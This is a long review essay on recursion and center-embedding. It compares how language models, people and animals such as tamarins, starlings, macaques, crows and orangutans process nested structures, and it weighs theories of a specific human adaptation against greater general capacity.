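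A successful probe shows that information is present in a model, but the model may not use it to choose the next word or answer a question. Removing units from a recurrent network gave more direct evidence of use, because it changed the network's answers. The models in the probing study are much older and smaller than GPT-5, so their internal activity cannot explain how GPT-5 correctly answers 98% of questions about doubly nested sentences.

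### Do models and people find the same sentences hard?

Amouyal and colleagues compared each difficult sentence with an easier version. For the sentence about the man, the teacher and the student, the easier version was "The student liked the teacher that called the man that sat". People did worse on the version with two levels of nesting. So did the Llama models with up to 11 billion parameters, and all the Qwen models when they answered without reasoning. The largest Llama models, GPT-4.1, o3 and GPT-5 did about equally well on both versions.

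The models had more trouble with garden-path sentences, which readers at first misinterpret. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", the deer seems to be what the man hunted until "ran" appears. People averaged 25.8% on four types of garden-path sentence, not far below their 32.3% on doubly nested ones. GPT-5 averaged 46.8% at low effort, less than half its score on doubly nested sentences. At high effort, its garden-path average rose to about 88%.

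Amouyal and colleagues suggest that nested sentences strain memory, which models have plenty of, while garden-path sentences require a reader to discard a wrong interpretation. They have not tested this explanation. Some answers that the test counts as errors may also be reasonable inferences. For example, if a man was hunting and a deer ran into the woods, many readers will conclude that he was hunting the deer.

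When Amouyal and colleagues ranked the seven types of sentence by difficulty, larger models generally came closer to the human order. The best match was o4-mini, with a rank correlation of 0.93, where 1 means an identical order. But with only seven types and 31 models, the highest correlation is probably partly luck. A model can also have a similar order to people but very different scores. On doubly nested sentences, the gap between people and the strongest models was more than 60 points.

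Language models' predictions also diverge from how people read. Oh and Linzen (2026) argue in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* that as mainstream language models have become better at predicting words, they have become less useful for studying how people do it. The National Science Foundation's *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities* describes eye-tracking research on difficult sentences, in which language models were good at predicting how readers respond to an unexpected word but much worse at explaining when confused readers go back and reread.

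## Is nesting a specific human adaptation or a product of greater capacity?

Comparing people with other animals might show what evolution changed in the human brain, which comparing people with language models cannot do. Hauser, Chomsky and Fitch proposed in 2002 that only humans have recursion. If humans evolved a special mechanism for nesting, other animals should fail at nesting even when they can remember all the items involved. If humans instead only remember more and learn faster than other animals, some animals should manage shallow nesting after enough training.

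### Syllables and birdsong

Fitch and Hauser (2004) tested cotton-top tamarins, small South American monkeys, on two kinds of strings of syllables. In one, the syllables alternated between a female voice (A) and a male voice (B), as in ABAB or ABABAB. In the other, all the A's came before an equal number of B's, as in AABB or AAABBB. Ten monkeys heard the alternating strings in their home cages for 20 minutes one evening, and ten heard the AABB strings. The next morning, each monkey heard eight new strings, four of each kind, and the researchers recorded whether it looked toward the loudspeaker, as monkeys tend to do when a sound is unexpected.

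The monkeys that had heard alternating strings looked in response to 72% of the strings that broke the pattern and 34% of those that followed it. The monkeys that had heard AABB strings looked equally rarely in response to both (29% and 31%). They also failed to tell the two kinds apart on four-syllable strings alone, so runs of three were not the problem. University students who listened for less than three minutes got 93% of answers right with alternating strings and 85% with AABB strings. Fitch and Hauser concluded that tamarins have a basic limitation in recognizing hierarchical structure spontaneously.

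But the students may not have recognized any hierarchical structure either. Ferrigno, Cheyette and colleagues (2020), in *Recursive sequence generation in monkeys, children, U.S. adults, and native Amazonians*, report that in later experiments with similar methods, people did not notice when the B's came in the wrong order for their A's. Liao, Brecht and colleagues (2022), in *Recursive sequence generation in crows*, add that people in one of these experiments did better with longer strings, although nesting should get harder with length. People were probably listening for how often the voice changed. The tamarins therefore failed a task that does not require nesting, and their failure is weak evidence about whether they could learn nesting. Fitch and Hauser wrote that the result might differ with training or in another species.

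Gentner, Fenn and colleagues (2006), in *Recursive syntactic pattern learning by songbirds*, built strings from recorded starling song, with "rattles" as A and "warbles" as B. They trained 11 starlings to respond to either AABB or ABAB strings and ignore the other kind. Nine birds learned to tell the two apart, after about 30,000 trials on average. The researchers then tested the first four birds to reach a steady level of performance. All four correctly classified strings with three and four sounds of each type, although they had trained only on strings with two of each.

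The starling experiment also had better controls. A bird could succeed by attending only to the first two sounds, or by listening for a B followed by an A, so the researchers played strings such as AAAA, ABBA and BAAB to rule out these shortcuts. The birds also distinguished strings with equal numbers of A's and B's from strings with unequal numbers, such as AAABB, so they had learned more than "some A's, then some B's". But any rattle could go with any warble, so a bird that could count to four had no need to match pairs. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in *Human Singularity and Symbolic Tree Structures*, regards the claim that birds have mastered such a grammar as fully refuted. Gentner and colleagues suggested that looking for differences of degree between species, for example in memory, may be more useful than looking for a single ability that only humans have.

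### Monkeys, children and brackets

In their 2020 experiment, Ferrigno and colleagues used items that came in pairs. They tested three rhesus macaques, 10 American adults, 50 American children aged three and four, and 37 adults from the Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, many of whom have had little schooling. On each trial, four brackets appeared in random positions, and the subject had to touch them in a particular order. All the subjects first learned two lists, `{ ( ) }` and `{ [ ] }`.

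The test combined the two inner pairs, which had never appeared together. The researchers accepted any order, so the subjects' choices showed what they had learned from the lists:

- `( [ ] )` is nested, and suggests a rule about matching pairs.
- `( [ ) ]` is crossed. A subject that has learned only that opening brackets come early and closing brackets come late should produce this order as often as the nested one.
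- `( ) [ ]` puts the pairs side by side. A subject that has learned only which bracket follows which should produce this order.

All three groups of people preferred the nested order to the crossed one. The monkeys produced the two equally often, so they had apparently learned positions. They then practiced two more lists, for an average of about 1,800 trials each, and took another test with new combinations. Two of the three monkeys now preferred the nested order, while the third put the pairs side by side.

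Critics have pointed out that a monkey could produce the nested order by combining position with association:

1. Touch the two opening brackets, because they came early in training: `( [`
2. Touch the bracket that always followed the last one in training: `]`
3. Touch the one that is left: `)`

To rule this out, Ferrigno and colleagues gave the monkeys 30 new lists of brackets, for which they had no learned associations to use. For the first five trials of each list, the researchers again accepted any order. After that, they rewarded only nested orders until the monkey got seven out of ten right. In the trials where any order counted, 55% of the nested or crossed responses were nested. Only one monkey, Beyoncé, clearly preferred nesting, choosing it in 34 of 50 such responses.

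The reply to the critics therefore depends largely on one animal. Even Beyoncé could have used a simpler rule, because the two brackets of a pair had the same shape and color. After touching the opening brackets, she only had to touch the remaining bracket that looked most like the last one she had touched. With two pairs, this rule always gives the nested order.

### Crows and a third pair

Liao and colleagues gave the same test to two carrion crows. The crows took eight days on average to learn each list, but they preferred the nested order in the first test, without the extra lists that the monkeys needed. The table compares nested orders for all the groups, first as a share of all responses, then as a share of nested and crossed responses only.

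| Subjects | Nested, of all responses | Nested, of nested and crossed |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 8% | 50% |
| American adults | 93% | at least 93% |
| Tsimane' adults | 63% | 74% |
| American children | 43% | 72% |
| Crows | 38% | 68% |
| Monkeys, first test | 26% | 48% |
| Monkeys, after two more lists | 25% | 72% |

In Scientific American's *Crows Perform Yet Another Skill Once Thought Distinctively Human*, the psychologist Arnaud Rey objects that the closing brackets had a border around them, both in this experiment and in the one with monkeys. The animals could have learned from the border which brackets come late, and simple associations between paired brackets could explain the rest. Rey thinks association can probably explain how people handle such sequences too, as he and his colleagues proposed in a 2012 study of baboons. Liao replied that a crow that had learned only from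 the borders would produce crossed and nested orders equally often. This is true, but it does not rule out that a crow used the borders and also matched each bracket to the last one it had pecked. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Chomsky was not convinced that either study showed an understanding of recursion.

To make such shortcuts less useful, Liao and colleagues trained the crows on two lists of three pairs each, then tested them on new mixtures. Six brackets can be arranged in 720 orders, only six of which are nested, so a crow pecking at random would produce a nested order less than 1% of the time. The crows produced one in 43% of their complete responses.

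Random pecking is too low a standard, however, because the crows had clearly learned something about brackets. Suppose a crow has pecked `( [ {` and has three closing brackets left. There are at least three ways it might continue:

- It pecks the closing brackets in any order. One order in six is nested, so it succeeds 17% of the time.
- It pecks `}`, the partner of the last bracket, and then guesses between `]` and `)`. It succeeds 50% of the time.
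- It keeps track of all the open brackets and pecks `} ] )`. It succeeds every time, apart from slips.

The crows nested the brackets on 65% of trials where every pair kept its position from training, but a crow could succeed on these by remembering positions. On the other trials, two pairs had held the same position in training, so remembering positions was not enough. Liao and colleagues regard success on these trials as compelling evidence of recursion, but the crows nested the brackets on only 31% of them. That is better than pecking the closing brackets in random order, but a crow that matched only the last opening bracket, and sometimes made mistakes, could have done as well. The fifth peck is the most informative, because the crow then has to return to an earlier bracket that is still open.

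The crows had also practiced with three pairs before the test, so the experiment did not show whether they could handle a new depth. Liao and colleagues chose not to test this because even children find it hard. When Cho and colleagues trained adults on one, two and three levels of a pattern that requires only counting, about 40% correctly handled the first sequence with four levels.

### Nested rhythms in orangutan calls

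All of these animals learned patterns that people had designed. De Gregorio, Gamba and Lameira (2025), in *Third‐order self‐embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, instead looked for nesting in natural calls. An experimenter crawled through a Sumatran forest under a sheet printed with tiger stripes or another pattern, and the researchers recorded 14 alarm responses from seven adult female orangutans. They grouped the calls by the length of the silences between them.

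| Level | Silence between units | Average time from one start to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Calls within a combination | up to 0.2 seconds | 0.26 seconds |
| Combinations within a bout | 0.2 to 2 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| Bouts within a series | 2 to 20 seconds | 8.7 seconds |

The units at each level followed one another at a fairly regular tempo, which the researchers describe as a regular rhythm inside a regular rhythm inside another. Earlier work had found two such levels in the long calls of male orangutans on Borneo. De Gregorio and colleagues argue that if recursion evolved gradually, it should appear in more than one ape species, in both sexes, and in different calls and situations. They conclude that the orangutan findings support this.

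The orangutan's calls have several levels, but no call has to match a particular later one, as a subject must match its verb, so the orangutan does not need to remember an unfinished group while it produces another. Three separate timing mechanisms running at different speeds could produce the same pattern. The combinations within a bout came more slowly when the sheet had an unnatural pattern than when it had tiger stripes, while the tempo at the other two levels did not change reliably, which would fit separate timers. Sorting the silences by length makes the intervals within each level more alike, so some of the regularity may come from the method.

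### The case for a specific adaptation

Robert Berwick and Chomsky have argued that a single genetic change produced Merge, the joining operation in Chomsky's later theory. If Merge is as simple as they think, it may not have needed many steps to evolve. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) reviews objections to this idea. One is that a minimal change that enabled recursion would not explain many features of language, which could have evolved gradually because even partial forms would have been useful for communication.

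Merge also may not have had to appear all at once. An early version might have joined two calls but been unable to reuse the result in further combinations. Dehaene notes that some wild primates may add a single "suffix" to a call, which would be a combination of this kind. Later versions might have allowed a second step, then a third. Only a mechanism that treats every level alike has no intermediate stage, and the evidence from people does not yet show that they have such a mechanism.

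Fitch has made a more modest proposal, which he calls "dendrophilia", or love of trees. He suggests that people tend to look for tree-like structure in any sequence, whether or not the task requires it, while animals might be able to learn such structure but do not look for it first. The bracket experiment fits this proposal well. During the first test, the monkeys got 68% of the familiar lists right and the children only 60%, yet the children preferred to nest the new pairs and the monkeys did not. Poor memory for the trained lists therefore cannot explain why the monkeys failed to nest. However, the children had been listening to sentences for at least three years, so their preference may be partly learned.

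Dehaene makes a stronger claim. He distinguishes five kinds of knowledge about sequences:

1. Transitions and timing: which item comes next, and when.
2. Chunks: groups of items that the brain treats as one unit.
3. Order: which item is first, second or third.
4. Algebraic patterns: a form that different items can share, such as the ABAB of "beriberi".
5. Nested trees: groups inside groups, to any depth.

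Animals have shown the first four in experiments. For example, monkeys can learn which picture comes third in a list, and rats can recognize patterns such as ABA. Dehaene thinks only the human brain can quickly learn and use nested trees. In his view, apes that learned dozens or hundreds of signs or symbols never combined them systematically using a complex grammar.

If this ability is general, it should appear outside language. In *The language of geometry*, people watched a sequence of positions on an octagon and predicted the next ones. The participants included schooled adults, preschoolers, and adults from the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with limited access to schooling, which made the study a better test of a universal ability than one with schooled adults alone. Participants detected simple regularities, such as rotation and symmetry, and readily combined them into larger patterns.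 This supports a broad human tendency to organize sequences hierarchically, but it does not show that the tendency is absent in other animals or that it extends to any depth.

Dehaene does not expect to find one brain region that handles all nested trees. Advanced mathematics mainly uses areas in the parietal and lower temporal lobes on both sides of the brain, not the classical language areas. Dehaene suggests that tree structures first evolved in a specialized circuit, perhaps for space or geometry, and later took on a more general role. This view is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single new circuit for grammar made humans unique.

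The best anatomical candidate for such a circuit is the connection between Broca's area and the temporal lobe, which Friederici considers essential for syntax. An arched bundle of fibers called the arcuate fasciculus links the two areas. In 2008, James Rilling and colleagues compared brain scans of humans, chimpanzees and macaques and found that this bundle had a prominent branch into the temporal lobe in humans. The branch was much smaller or absent in the other two species.

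This is a real difference between human brains and those of our relatives, in a place where we might expect a specific adaptation for syntax. But we can't tell from the size of a bundle what signals it carries. A larger connection would also help speakers link the sounds of words with the movements that produce them, whether or not they nested any clauses. And since chimpanzees seem to have a smaller version of the same connection, the difference could be one of degree.

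### The case for greater capacity

Cantlon and Piantadosi, who also worked on the bracket experiment with monkeys, argue that people are unique because the human brain has a greater information capacity, not because it has a special mechanism for nesting. Greater capacity means that the brain can store more information and pass more of it between its parts in a given time. In their view, this increase, together with learning, would explain everything else that seems special about people, including language, mathematics and complex tool use.

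They link capacity to the number and density of neurons in the cortex. A species' number of cortical neurons depends on how many precursor cells an embryo has and how long it produces neurons. This period is longer in humans than in other primates, so evolution could have raised capacity throughout the cortex by extending an existing process. Most regions of the cortex are larger in humans than in other primates, and even the prefrontal cortex seems to be mainly an enlarged version of the chimpanzee's.

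Results from crows offer some support for the view that nesting is a product of greater capacity. Cantlon and Piantadosi report that corvids, the family that includes crows, have neural densities similar to those of monkeys, and the crows did at least as well as the monkeys on bracket tasks. The ancestors of birds and primates separated more than 320 million years ago, and birds have no layered cortex like ours. Similar performance is therefore easier to explain by similar capacity than by a nesting mechanism inherited from a common ancestor. But two crows and three monkeys are too few to establish a link between performance and neuron number.

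The theory makes three predictions:

1. Other species should have some success at every ability that researchers have considered uniquely human.
2. Humans should do measurably better on basic tests of learning and memory, including those that involve only a few items.
3. Small increases in capacity should sometimes produce new kinds of behavior.

The bracket experiments are consistent with the first prediction, but much more evidence supports the second. In one task, people needed 30 trials to distinguish sequences with 90% accuracy, while macaques needed 400. In another, monkeys forgot items about three times as fast as people did, and pigeons about three times as fast as monkeys.

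The third prediction matters most for recursion, because it explains how a difference in degree could look like a difference in kind. Cantlon and Piantadosi use the sequence ABAB as an example. An animal that can hold only AB or ABA in memory cannot notice that AB repeats. If it can hold one more item, it can discover a rule and apply it to longer sequences. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the same example to show that a gradual increase in one ability can create a new one.

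The same argument applies to nesting. Suppose an animal can hold three items at a time and hears the sequence A1 A2 B2 B1:

```
First three items:   A1 A2 B2
Last three items:       A2 B2 B1
```

In the nested sequence A1 A2 B2 B1, an animal that can hold fewer than four items in memory can learn that A2 goes with B2. It cannot learn that A1 goes with B1, because the two are never in its memory together. If it could hold four items, it could learn both pairs. It would need no new mechanism for nesting, as long as it could already learn that two things go together.

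Cantlon and Piantadosi tested the general idea with a computer model that looks for short rules to describe sequences. For the sequence abbabbabb, it might find the rule "pair a with bb, then repeat three times". A rule is useful only if it is shorter than the sequence, because otherwise the model might as well memorize the sequence. Very short sequences usually have no shorter rule, so the model began to find useful rules only when it could remember more than four or five items.

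This shows that a learner needs enough memory to discover a pattern, but not that memory is enough. The macaques learned lists of four brackets and still arranged new brackets by position at first. In another experiment that Cantlon and Piantadosi describe, chimpanzees with a year of practice saw numerals flash on a screen and then touched their locations in order. With five numerals, their accuracy was generally within the human range. A memory of that size has room for two nested pairs, so a shortage of space alone does not explain why apes don't nest. Capacity also includes the speed of learning, which could explain it. But the theory is harder to disprove if space, speed or communication between brain areas can each count as the explanation.

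Cantlon and Piantadosi also cite a theorem that computers can recognize only finite-state languages if their memory grows more slowly than log log n, where n is the length of the input. A little more memory therefore makes a new class of languages possible. But the theorem concerns how fast memory grows as inputs get longer without limit. Monkeys and people both have a fixed amount of memory, so both fall in the same class under the theorem, and it cannot explain why people can handle one or two more levels of nesting.

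### Where the predictions differ

The two accounts often explain the same observation differently. One project taught a child and a bonobo, both two years old when testing began, to use a keyboard of symbols and to understand spoken English. Over nine months, the child's utterances grew from about 1.9 to 3.2 morphemes, or meaningful parts of words, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.2. The bonobo could distinguish "Put some water in the coke" from "Put some coke in the water", but had trouble with sentences such as "Give the peas and the sweet potatoes to Kelly".

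Cantlon and Piantadosi think the sentence about Kelly contained too many things for the bonobo to remember at once. Someone who believes in a specific adaptation could instead say that the bonobo could not combine "the peas" and "the sweet potatoes" into a single unit. Testing sentences with the same length and number of objects, but without the joined phrase, would help distinguish between these explanations.

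The accounts make different predictions about several other findings:

| Possible finding | Specific adaptation | Greater general capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Animals extend nesting to a depth they have not practiced | Unlikely | Likely, in animals with enough memory |
| People infer nesting sooner than animals with equal memory and learning speed | Yes | No |
| Children with better general memory nest more often | Possible, but not predicted | Yes |
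| Brain damage impairs nesting but leaves general memory and learning intact | Yes | No |
| Unrelated species with similar neuron numbers nest equally well | No | Yes |

Fitch's version, dendrophilia, is less strict than the table suggests. It predicts that people will look for nesting first, but allows that animals can learn it with more practice. The monkeys' improvement after extra training therefore counts against the claim that only humans can nest, but not against dendrophilia. In an earlier study that Ferrigno and colleagues mention, monkeys also learned to repeat a spatial sequence in reverse, as nesting requires.

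The best evidence that general memory matters comes from the bracket experiment, in which children who could repeat longer lists of digits preferred nested to crossed orders more often. Digit memory accounted for about 17% of the variation between children, and age for less than 1%. But the analysis covered only about two dozen children, and the result was of borderline statistical significance. It is also possible that better memory helps children apply a nesting rule accurately but does not help them discover it.

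Ferrigno and colleagues used a statistical model to separate slips from strategies. They estimated that, after extra training, the monkeys made at least one slip in 24% of trials, compared with 14% for the children. Without any slips, the difference in how often the two groups nested would shrink from 17 percentage points to 10. By this estimate, a little over a third of the difference came from accuracy and the rest from strategy. One monkey, Beyoncé, was more likely to be using a recursive strategy than two-thirds of the human participants. This does not seem to be an ability that every human has and every monkey lacks, though three monkeys are too few to show what is typical of their species.

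### An enlarged memory for sequences

A specific adaptation might also be an increase in one kind of memory. Christiansen and Chater argue that humans evolved complex skills for learning sequences, which language later came to rely on. They cite evidence from genetics, other primates and brain research. They do not think a recursive rule evolved, but the change would still be specific, because it would have improved memory for sequences more than other kinds of memory, such as memory for faces or places.

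The larger connection between Broca's area and the temporal lobe could be part of such a change. If the temporal lobe supplies words and the frontal lobe helps to keep them in order, a larger connection might let people hold a longer sequence while they work on part of it. An anatomist who found a much more developed structure in humans and a psychologist who found a longer memory span could then be describing the same adaptation.

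Unlike a general increase in capacity, this idea predicts that the human advantage should be greatest when order matters. Existing comparisons are not enough to test this. Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate that people can remember about 50 times as many pictures as baboons can. In a test of memory for a sequence of locations, baboons were reliably better than chance with up to four items and people with up to six. The human advantage appears smaller for sequences, but the picture test measures long-term memory, while the location test measures memory over a few seconds. A fair comparison would test both species on the same items after the same delay, asking them to recognize the items in one condition and reproduce their order in the other.

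## When is a difference between brains and networks one of degree?

A brain and an artificial network differ in degree, rather than in kind, when they follow the same procedure and only some quantity differs, such as how many words they can remember. For example, people and baboons differ in degree if people only hold longer sequences in memory, but in kind if people do different things with the items they hold. It is often impossible to tell from test scores whether a difference is one of degree or kind.

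### Two systems with the same scores

Suppose two systems read center-embedded sentences and choose the singular or plural form of each verb. System A uses the same rule at every level, matching each verb to the most recent subject that still needs a verb. It has a 5% chance of forgetting each subject, and we count every forgotten subject as an error. System B forgets just as often, but it has learned a separate routine for each depth up to three. In a deeper sentence, it applies its depth-three routine to the four innermost verbs and guesses the forms of the others.

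A sentence of depth d has d + 1 subjects, so the probability that system A gets every verb right is 0.95^(d+1). At depth five, that is 0.95⁶, or 74%. System B has to remember four subjects and guess two verbs correctly, which gives 0.95⁴ × 0.5², or 20%. The last two columns show the scores if both systems forget only 1% of subjects.

| Depth | A | B | A, better memory | B, better memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
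| 1 | 90% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| 2 | 86% | 86% | 97% | 97% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% | 96% | 96% |
| 4 | 77% | 41% | 95% | 48% |
| 5 | 74% | 20% | 94% | 24% |

Up to depth three, the two systems score the same, and better memory helps them equally. At depth five, better memory raises system A's score by 20 points but system B's by only 4. If system A had room for only four subjects, it would fail at depth five too, but room for two more would fix this.

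### Five criteria

The effect of added memory is therefore one criterion. If a system has a general rule, its depth limit should rise smoothly as its memory improves, without further instruction.

Another test is whether a system can apply a rule at nesting depths absent from its training data. Small networks trained on artificial languages have mostly failed this test. The test is hard to apply to large language models because their training text may well include linguists' examples of deep nesting.

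Errors are a third criterion, and they give better evidence against a shared procedure than for one. At depth five, system B's extra errors all fall on the two outermost verbs, while system A's errors fall equally on all six. But matching errors can have different causes. Lakretz and colleagues review theories that explain human limits by limited resources, interference between words or the rarity of a structure, all of which predict trouble with nested sentences.

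More direct evidence comes from disabling a mechanism, which should affect every level if that mechanism serves them all. In the Italian recurrent network, the outer subject depended on one long-range unit and the inner subject on other units, so that network resembled system B.

The last criterion is how much language a system needs in order to learn. Two systems could end up with the same procedure after very different amounts of training. They would then differ in how they learn, but not in how they handle a nested sentence.

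### A child's words and a model's

In *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition*, Ziv, Lan and colleagues (2026) converted the training data of several models into years of human experience. They assumed that a child hears about 30,000 words a day and counted each token (the word or word piece that a model reads) as roughly one word.

| Model | Training text | Human equivalent |
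|---|---|---|
| Small networks trained on speech to children | 8.6 million tokens | 10 months |
| Model trained on a child-sized collection of text | 100 million tokens | 9 years |
| GPT-2 | about 8 billion tokens | 730 years |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | about 9 trillion tokens | 821,250 years |

Ziv and colleagues think that children can learn from so little language because they start with a bias toward hierarchical rules. To turn "The boy who is singing can dance" into a question, an English-speaking child moves "can", the auxiliary verb of the main clause, to the front. Children do not seem to consider moving the first auxiliary, "is", which would produce "Is the boy who singing can dance?" Ziv and colleagues cite work from 2023 in which at least some neural networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule.

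The kinds of sentences in the training data matter as well as the amount of data. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found that center-embedded sentences lead a language model to prefer hierarchical rules. When a verb directly follows its subject, a model can predict it from the previous word alone, but a relative clause between them makes this shortcut inefficient. Training on about as many words as a child hears can also be enough to learn much of grammar. Oh and Linzen report that models in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition with a limit of 100 million words, have learned robust generalizations about language. The enormous training sets of current models therefore don't show that networks need that much text to learn grammar, but none of this work establishes how much they need for deep nesting.

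### Would more time and memory help a language model?

Ziv and colleagues also argue that people have a competence that limited memory hides, and that nothing suggests the same of language models. People find the sentence "The mouse that the cat that the dog chased bit died" hard, and the difficulty varies with the depth of nesting and the choice of nouns. If human grammar ruled out this much nesting, the sentence should simply sound wrong, like "John ate apple the". Ziv and colleagues therefore conclude, like Miller and Chomsky, that the grammar allows the sentence but limited memory makes it hard to process. They see no reason to think that more or less time and working memory would change how language models handle center-embedding.

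Gradual difficulty also fits the usage-based account of Christiansen and Chater, which weakens the argument about people. The claim about models conflicts with an experiment by Hahn and colleagues, in which reducing a model's memory did change its behavior. They varied how many of the last 20 words the model kept on average. When it kept about 17 or more, it behaved much like a reader with perfect memory. When it kept about four or fewer, its predictions for nested sentences barely depended on the nouns in them. Between these extremes, for example at ten words, it had trouble with the same nested sentences as people. However, Hahn and colleagues added the memory limit themselves, and GPT-2, which supplied the knowledge of English, does not produce the human-like difficulty without it. This partly supports Ziv and colleagues, who mainly argue against the idea that current language models are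 already good theories of human language.

Written reasoning provides the opposite test, because it gives a model more steps and more memory. Amouyal and colleagues tested the Qwen 3 models with reasoning switched on and off. On sentences with two levels of center-embedding, reasoning raised accuracy by 35 points for the model with 1.7 billion parameters, 33 for the 4-billion model and 20 for the 8-billion model. The 14-billion model lost 4 points and the 32-billion model gained 19. The smallest model, with fewer than 1.7 billion parameters, got much worse, so extra steps evidently help only a model that can already use them.

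These questions covered only one depth. In the CenterBench experiment by Madhusudan and colleagues, reasoning kept Claude 3.7 Sonnet accurate on simple questions at all six depths, so it raised the depth limit as well as the average score. The claim by Ziv and colleagues is wrong if it covers models that reason in writing. It is more plausible for models that answer directly, because more time would not give such a model extra steps.

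A defender of the argument could fairly object that written reasoning is a deliberate method, unlike ordinary comprehension, but the same objection applies to people working on paper. If improvement on paper reveals a hidden competence in people, improvement through written reasoning should reveal one in models too. The evidence that people improve on paper is mixed.

Other researchers look for competence that a model has learned but fails to use. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes Roni Katzir, one of Ziv's co-authors, as writing that "further time and resources are of no use" to language models. The paper suggests treating the probabilities a model assigns to sentences as its competence and its answers to prompts as its performance. *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (2024) compared models' answers with the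 information inside them and found more linguistic knowledge inside than their answers showed. Extra training to follow instructions improved the answers but hardly changed that knowledge.

A model's failure on a test can therefore be as misleading as its success. According to *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), researchers often doubt that a model's good answers reflect competence, but rarely consider that a model may be competent and still answer badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that cannot answer in the format a test requires, but still assigns suitable probabilities to the possible completions. Such a gap between knowledge and performance does not establish competence in Chomsky's sense, because the knowledge that the model fails to use could still be a set of separate routines for a few depths of embedding.

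### Correct or merely likely

Ziv and colleagues add that people distinguish what is correct from what is likely. For example, "The keys to the cabinet is on the table" is a mistake people are likely to make, while a doubly nested sentence is correct but rare. A language model provides only probabilities, and Ziv and colleagues doubt that it represents correctness separately.

Researchers can remove some of the difference with a correction. Lappin describes a formula that brings a model's probabilities closer to people's ratings of how natural a sentence sounds:

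score of S = (log P_m(S) − log P_u(S)) / |S|

P_m(S) is the probability that the model assigns to sentence S, P_u(S) is the probability based only on how common its words are, and |S| is the sentence's length. The correction stops a sentence from scoring badly just because it is long or contains rare words. But it does not correct for rare structures, so a doubly nested sentence of common words could still get a low score. The objection by Ziv and colleagues therefore remains strongest for nested sentences like these, which matter most here.

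### A memory that keeps too much

Oh and Linzen see memory as the main reason language models predict words differently from people, and they distinguish two kinds. Long-term memory gives models facts that many readers never learned. For example, a model is likely to predict "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of". Short-term memory gives models almost perfect access to earlier words in a text, even thousands of words back.

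Short-term memory matters more for nesting. In "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", readers struggle to connect "ate" with "the rat", but the models' probabilities do not predict how much readers slow down there. Transformers also make fewer errors than people on sentences such as "The keys on the table is rusty". Oh and Linzen suggest that nouns interfere little with each other in the models because the models can search for many earlier words at once. Oh and Linzen call the evidence preliminary, since most of it comes from ordinary texts not designed to test memory.

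If models differed from people only in having better memory, the difference would be one of degree, but Lappin suggests that people also filter out and suppress information more than models do. In experiments he cites, people rated bad sentences somewhat higher and good ones somewhat lower after a text, even an irrelevant one. A preceding picture had little or no such effect on people, but it did affect the models. Reducing a model's memory would not by itself teach it what to ignore. However, these experiments did not use deeply nested sentences, so filtering may have little to do with nesting depth.

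### Transformers that forget

If models differ from people because they remember too much, limiting their memory should make them more like people. Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond Static and Linear* with small transformers of two or four layers, trained from scratch on three collections of text. Some versions gave less weight to more distant words, and others could attend in each layer only to the last two, three or five tokens. In two others, the memory loss depended on which words came in between.

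One of these designs, the forgetting gate, gives every word a number f between 0 and 1. Before the network rescales its attention weights to add up to 1, it multiplies the weight of an earlier word by the f of every word after it. Suppose a network has read "the cats the dog chases" and must predict "run". With invented values of 0.9 for the second "the", 0.6 for "dog" and 0.8 for "chases", the weight of "cats" falls to 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 ≈ 0.43 times its original value. A network that forgets only by distance would reduce the weight by the same factor whatever the three words were.

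Bu and colleagues measured how well each network's predictions explained reading times in six datasets. None of the memory limits improved the fit over the plain transformer by a statistically significant amount, and the strict limits of two to five tokens made it significantly worse. A design sensitive to the words in between fit best in five of the six training setups. That trend is consistent with theories in which similar words interfere with each other, but it could be due to chance.

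Earlier studies disagreed about whether a preference for recent words improves the fit to reading times. Two, from 2024 and 2025, found that it did. Thamma and Heilbron (2025), in *Human-like Fleeting Memory Improves Language Learning but Impairs Reading Time Prediction*, found that it made the fit worse. Their networks remembered the latest few words perfectly and older words less and less well. To isolate the effect of forgetting, they compared each network with one that had perfect memory but the same starting values and order of training text.

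Forgetting helped the networks learn. On a test of whether a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, forgetting raised accuracy by about 1 percentage point in networks trained on 10 million words and by 2.3 points in those trained on 100 million. The benefit disappeared if forgetting began immediately, without the short period of perfect memory. Thamma and Heilbron think that forgetting directs a network toward nearby words, where most grammatical links are, and expect the benefit to shrink with much larger training sets. But the networks that forgot predicted human reading times less well than those with perfect memory. Neither the amount of training data nor memorization of rare words explained this.

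Forgetting with distance is evidently not enough to make a transformer match human reading. Human memory also depends on what the words are, so this does not refute Oh and Linzen. Hahn and colleagues allowed for this, and their model reproduced human difficulty with nesting. The test was different for the networks that learned with a limited memory, because the reading times came mostly from stories, newspapers and other ordinary sentences. Researchers could retrain the same networks and test them on sentences with one, two and three levels of center-embedding.

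### Equal scores and different mechanisms

A network might match people on every nested sentence and still work differently. *Lost in Translation* (Tosato, Tikeng Notsawo and colleagues, 2024) explains this using the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between what a system computes, the steps it takes and the physical parts that carry them out. For example, a stack and a queue can both produce a nested order, but they take different steps. A laptop and a brain could take the same steps with different parts.

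Similar internal activity also does not prove that brains and networks process sentences alike. Researchers can often predict brain recordings from a network's activity, but Tosato and colleagues point out that this works with transformers that predict the next word, transformers that fill in missing words, and recurrent networks, although these take different steps. They recommend disabling or stimulating parts of each system and comparing the effects. For nesting, it would be best to compare errors at different depths.

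A mechanism found only in brains would not show that networks cannot handle nesting, because networks might do the same job another way. Even if people store unfinished clauses through slow changes in the excitability of neurons, transformers, which have no such neurons, might use attention instead. Networks with a stack of slots in their hidden state can already keep track of open brackets, up to any depth for which they have enough units. To show that a type of network cannot handle nesting, researchers would need a proof about that type. Repeated failures in training would be weaker evidence, because a different training method might succeed.

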